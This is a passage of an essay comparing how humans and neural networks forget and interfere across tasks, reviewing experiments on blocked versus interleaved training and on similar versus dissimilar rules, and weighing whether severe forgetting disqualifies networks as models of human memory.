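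Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting the other. Other groups switched gardens every 20 trials, every two trials, or at random. Everyone then took a test on new trees, with the gardens mixed and no feedback.

The group that switched gardens only once in training scored highest. It beat the randomly mixed group by about half a standard deviation, even on test trials where the garden had just changed. People trained on mixed gardens were more likely to blur the two rules into one and let leafiness affect their choices in the branchiness garden.

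Networks trained on images of the same trees and gardens did the opposite. They soon reached the highest possible performance on both tasks when training was mixed, but fell to chance after every switch when it was blocked.

This result counts against Hetherington and Seidenberg's reply. People did better with strict blocking, so they did not need the reminders that the network needed. But the result shows only that blocking was less harmful than mixing, and people may still have forgotten some of what they learned about the first garden. When Flesch and colleagues used rules that combined leafiness and branchiness and were hard to put into words, blocked training no longer gave higher scores, although it still helped people keep the rules separate.

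The networks were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn to see trees while learning the rules. In an experiment with new participants, people who sorted trees by leafiness and branchiness before training gained the most from blocking. Flesch and colleagues gave a network similar knowledge by first training another network to compress unlabelled pictures of trees into two numbers, which came to represent roughly those two features. Starting from this, the main network retained some of the first task after a switch but still forgot much of it. Prior knowledge therefore explains part of the difference between people and networks here, as Hetherington would have expected.

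*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) proposes an explanation for the rest. It gives a network a task signal that fades slowly, so when tasks alternate quickly, the signal for one is still present during the next. It also adds a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, to tie each task to its own hidden units. With these changes, the network benefits from blocking as people do, which backpropagation alone does not achieve.

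### A rule that replaces another

Flesch and colleagues' two rules concerned different features of the trees. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) studied rules that resembled each other in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, and found that many people behaved like networks that forget.

Their 305 participants learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter location was a fixed angle from its summer location, say 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without any announcement that the task had changed. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30 degrees for the Near group, and shifted by 180 degrees for the Far group. After another 120 trials, the original plants came back, and participants no longer received feedback on their winter answers.

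Holton and colleagues trained one small linear network on each participant's exact sequence of trials. When the original plants returned, the Near networks had completely lost the old angle and applied the new one. The Far networks went back to the old angle without any interference. They had learned the very different rule in a separate set of hidden patterns, orthogonal to the first, whereas the Near networks had adapted the patterns they already had, a kind of reuse that Lee and colleagues had described in networks.

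People showed the same pattern more weakly. Their probability of using the second rule on the old plants was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group, whereas in the networks the difference was close to 1. But people in the Near group were sharply divided. Of the 80 who had learned the second rule, 38 mostly applied it to the old plants and 42 mostly returned to the first rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters.

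The two kinds of people also differed on measures that were not used to classify them. Holton and colleagues compared them with two kinds of networks. Those with small starting weights reshape their hidden features to fit the task (the "rich" regime), while those with large starting weights hardly change their hidden features (the "lazy" regime). In the table, a perfect answer scores 1 and guessing averages 0.5.

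| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in winter accuracy when new plants arrived | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy for summer locations | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule to something new but worse at remembering individual plants, where no rule could help. They were also worse at saying whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (75.5 per cent correct, against 90.2 for the others). The networks differed in the same directions. Among both people and networks, the learners that made the most use of what the tasks had in common also had more interference.

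Lumpers may not have forgotten the first rule, however. Someone who sees the angle change from 120 to 150 degrees could reasonably conclude that the planet has changed, and use the new angle for every plant from then on. Lumpers got no winter feedback to correct this. Quick relearning would have suggested that the first rule was still there, but the experiment did not test for it. Lumpers' answers also stayed fairly close to the right ones even after a complete change of rule, because using an angle that is wrong by 30 degrees still gives an accuracy of 0.83.

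*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) also reports interference in both people and a network when the dimensions of two tasks were similar but not identical. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that when two tasks were mixed together, people performed worse if the tasks had similar structures than if they had different ones. Mixing tasks, the usual remedy for forgetting in networks, can therefore cause interference in people.

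### Whether severe forgetting disqualifies a network

McCloskey and Cohen's side can still make a strong case from these results. When adults learned arbitrary lists or sequences in strict order, they kept about half or more of the old material, while standard networks lost nearly all of it. Blocked training even helped people learn the two garden rules, so they can't have been relying on the reminders of old material that networks need. People failed most clearly when the old and new material were easy to confuse and they had little reason to keep them apart. A standard network fails even when a picture of the garden shows which task it faces.

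A defender of the networks can reply that severe forgetting counts against a model only if people do not show it on the same task. Later researchers found that people forget this severely on some tasks but not on others. Holton and colleagues' networks correctly predicted that a second rule would interfere more with people's memory of the first if the two rules were similar than if they were very different. A model designed never to forget, like McLaren's, would not have predicted this. The two-memory theory also treats a standard network as a model of only the slow-learning memory, so severe forgetting of arbitrary pairs does not count against the network.

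This defence makes the networks harder to test. If small starting weights reproduce lumpers and large ones reproduce splitters, researchers can choose weights to match either result after the fact. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that starting weights have no direct biological counterpart, and that they do not know whether the same people would be lumpers in a different task. The match explains less than it seems to until someone can identify lumpers beforehand.

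On balance, the 1989 inference holds for the kind of memory that Barnes and Underwood tested, where people and standard networks do differ, but not for learning in general. Abrupt forgetting may even make a network a better model of people when the new task is a slight variation on the old one, since nearly half of the people in the Near group also gave up the first rule.
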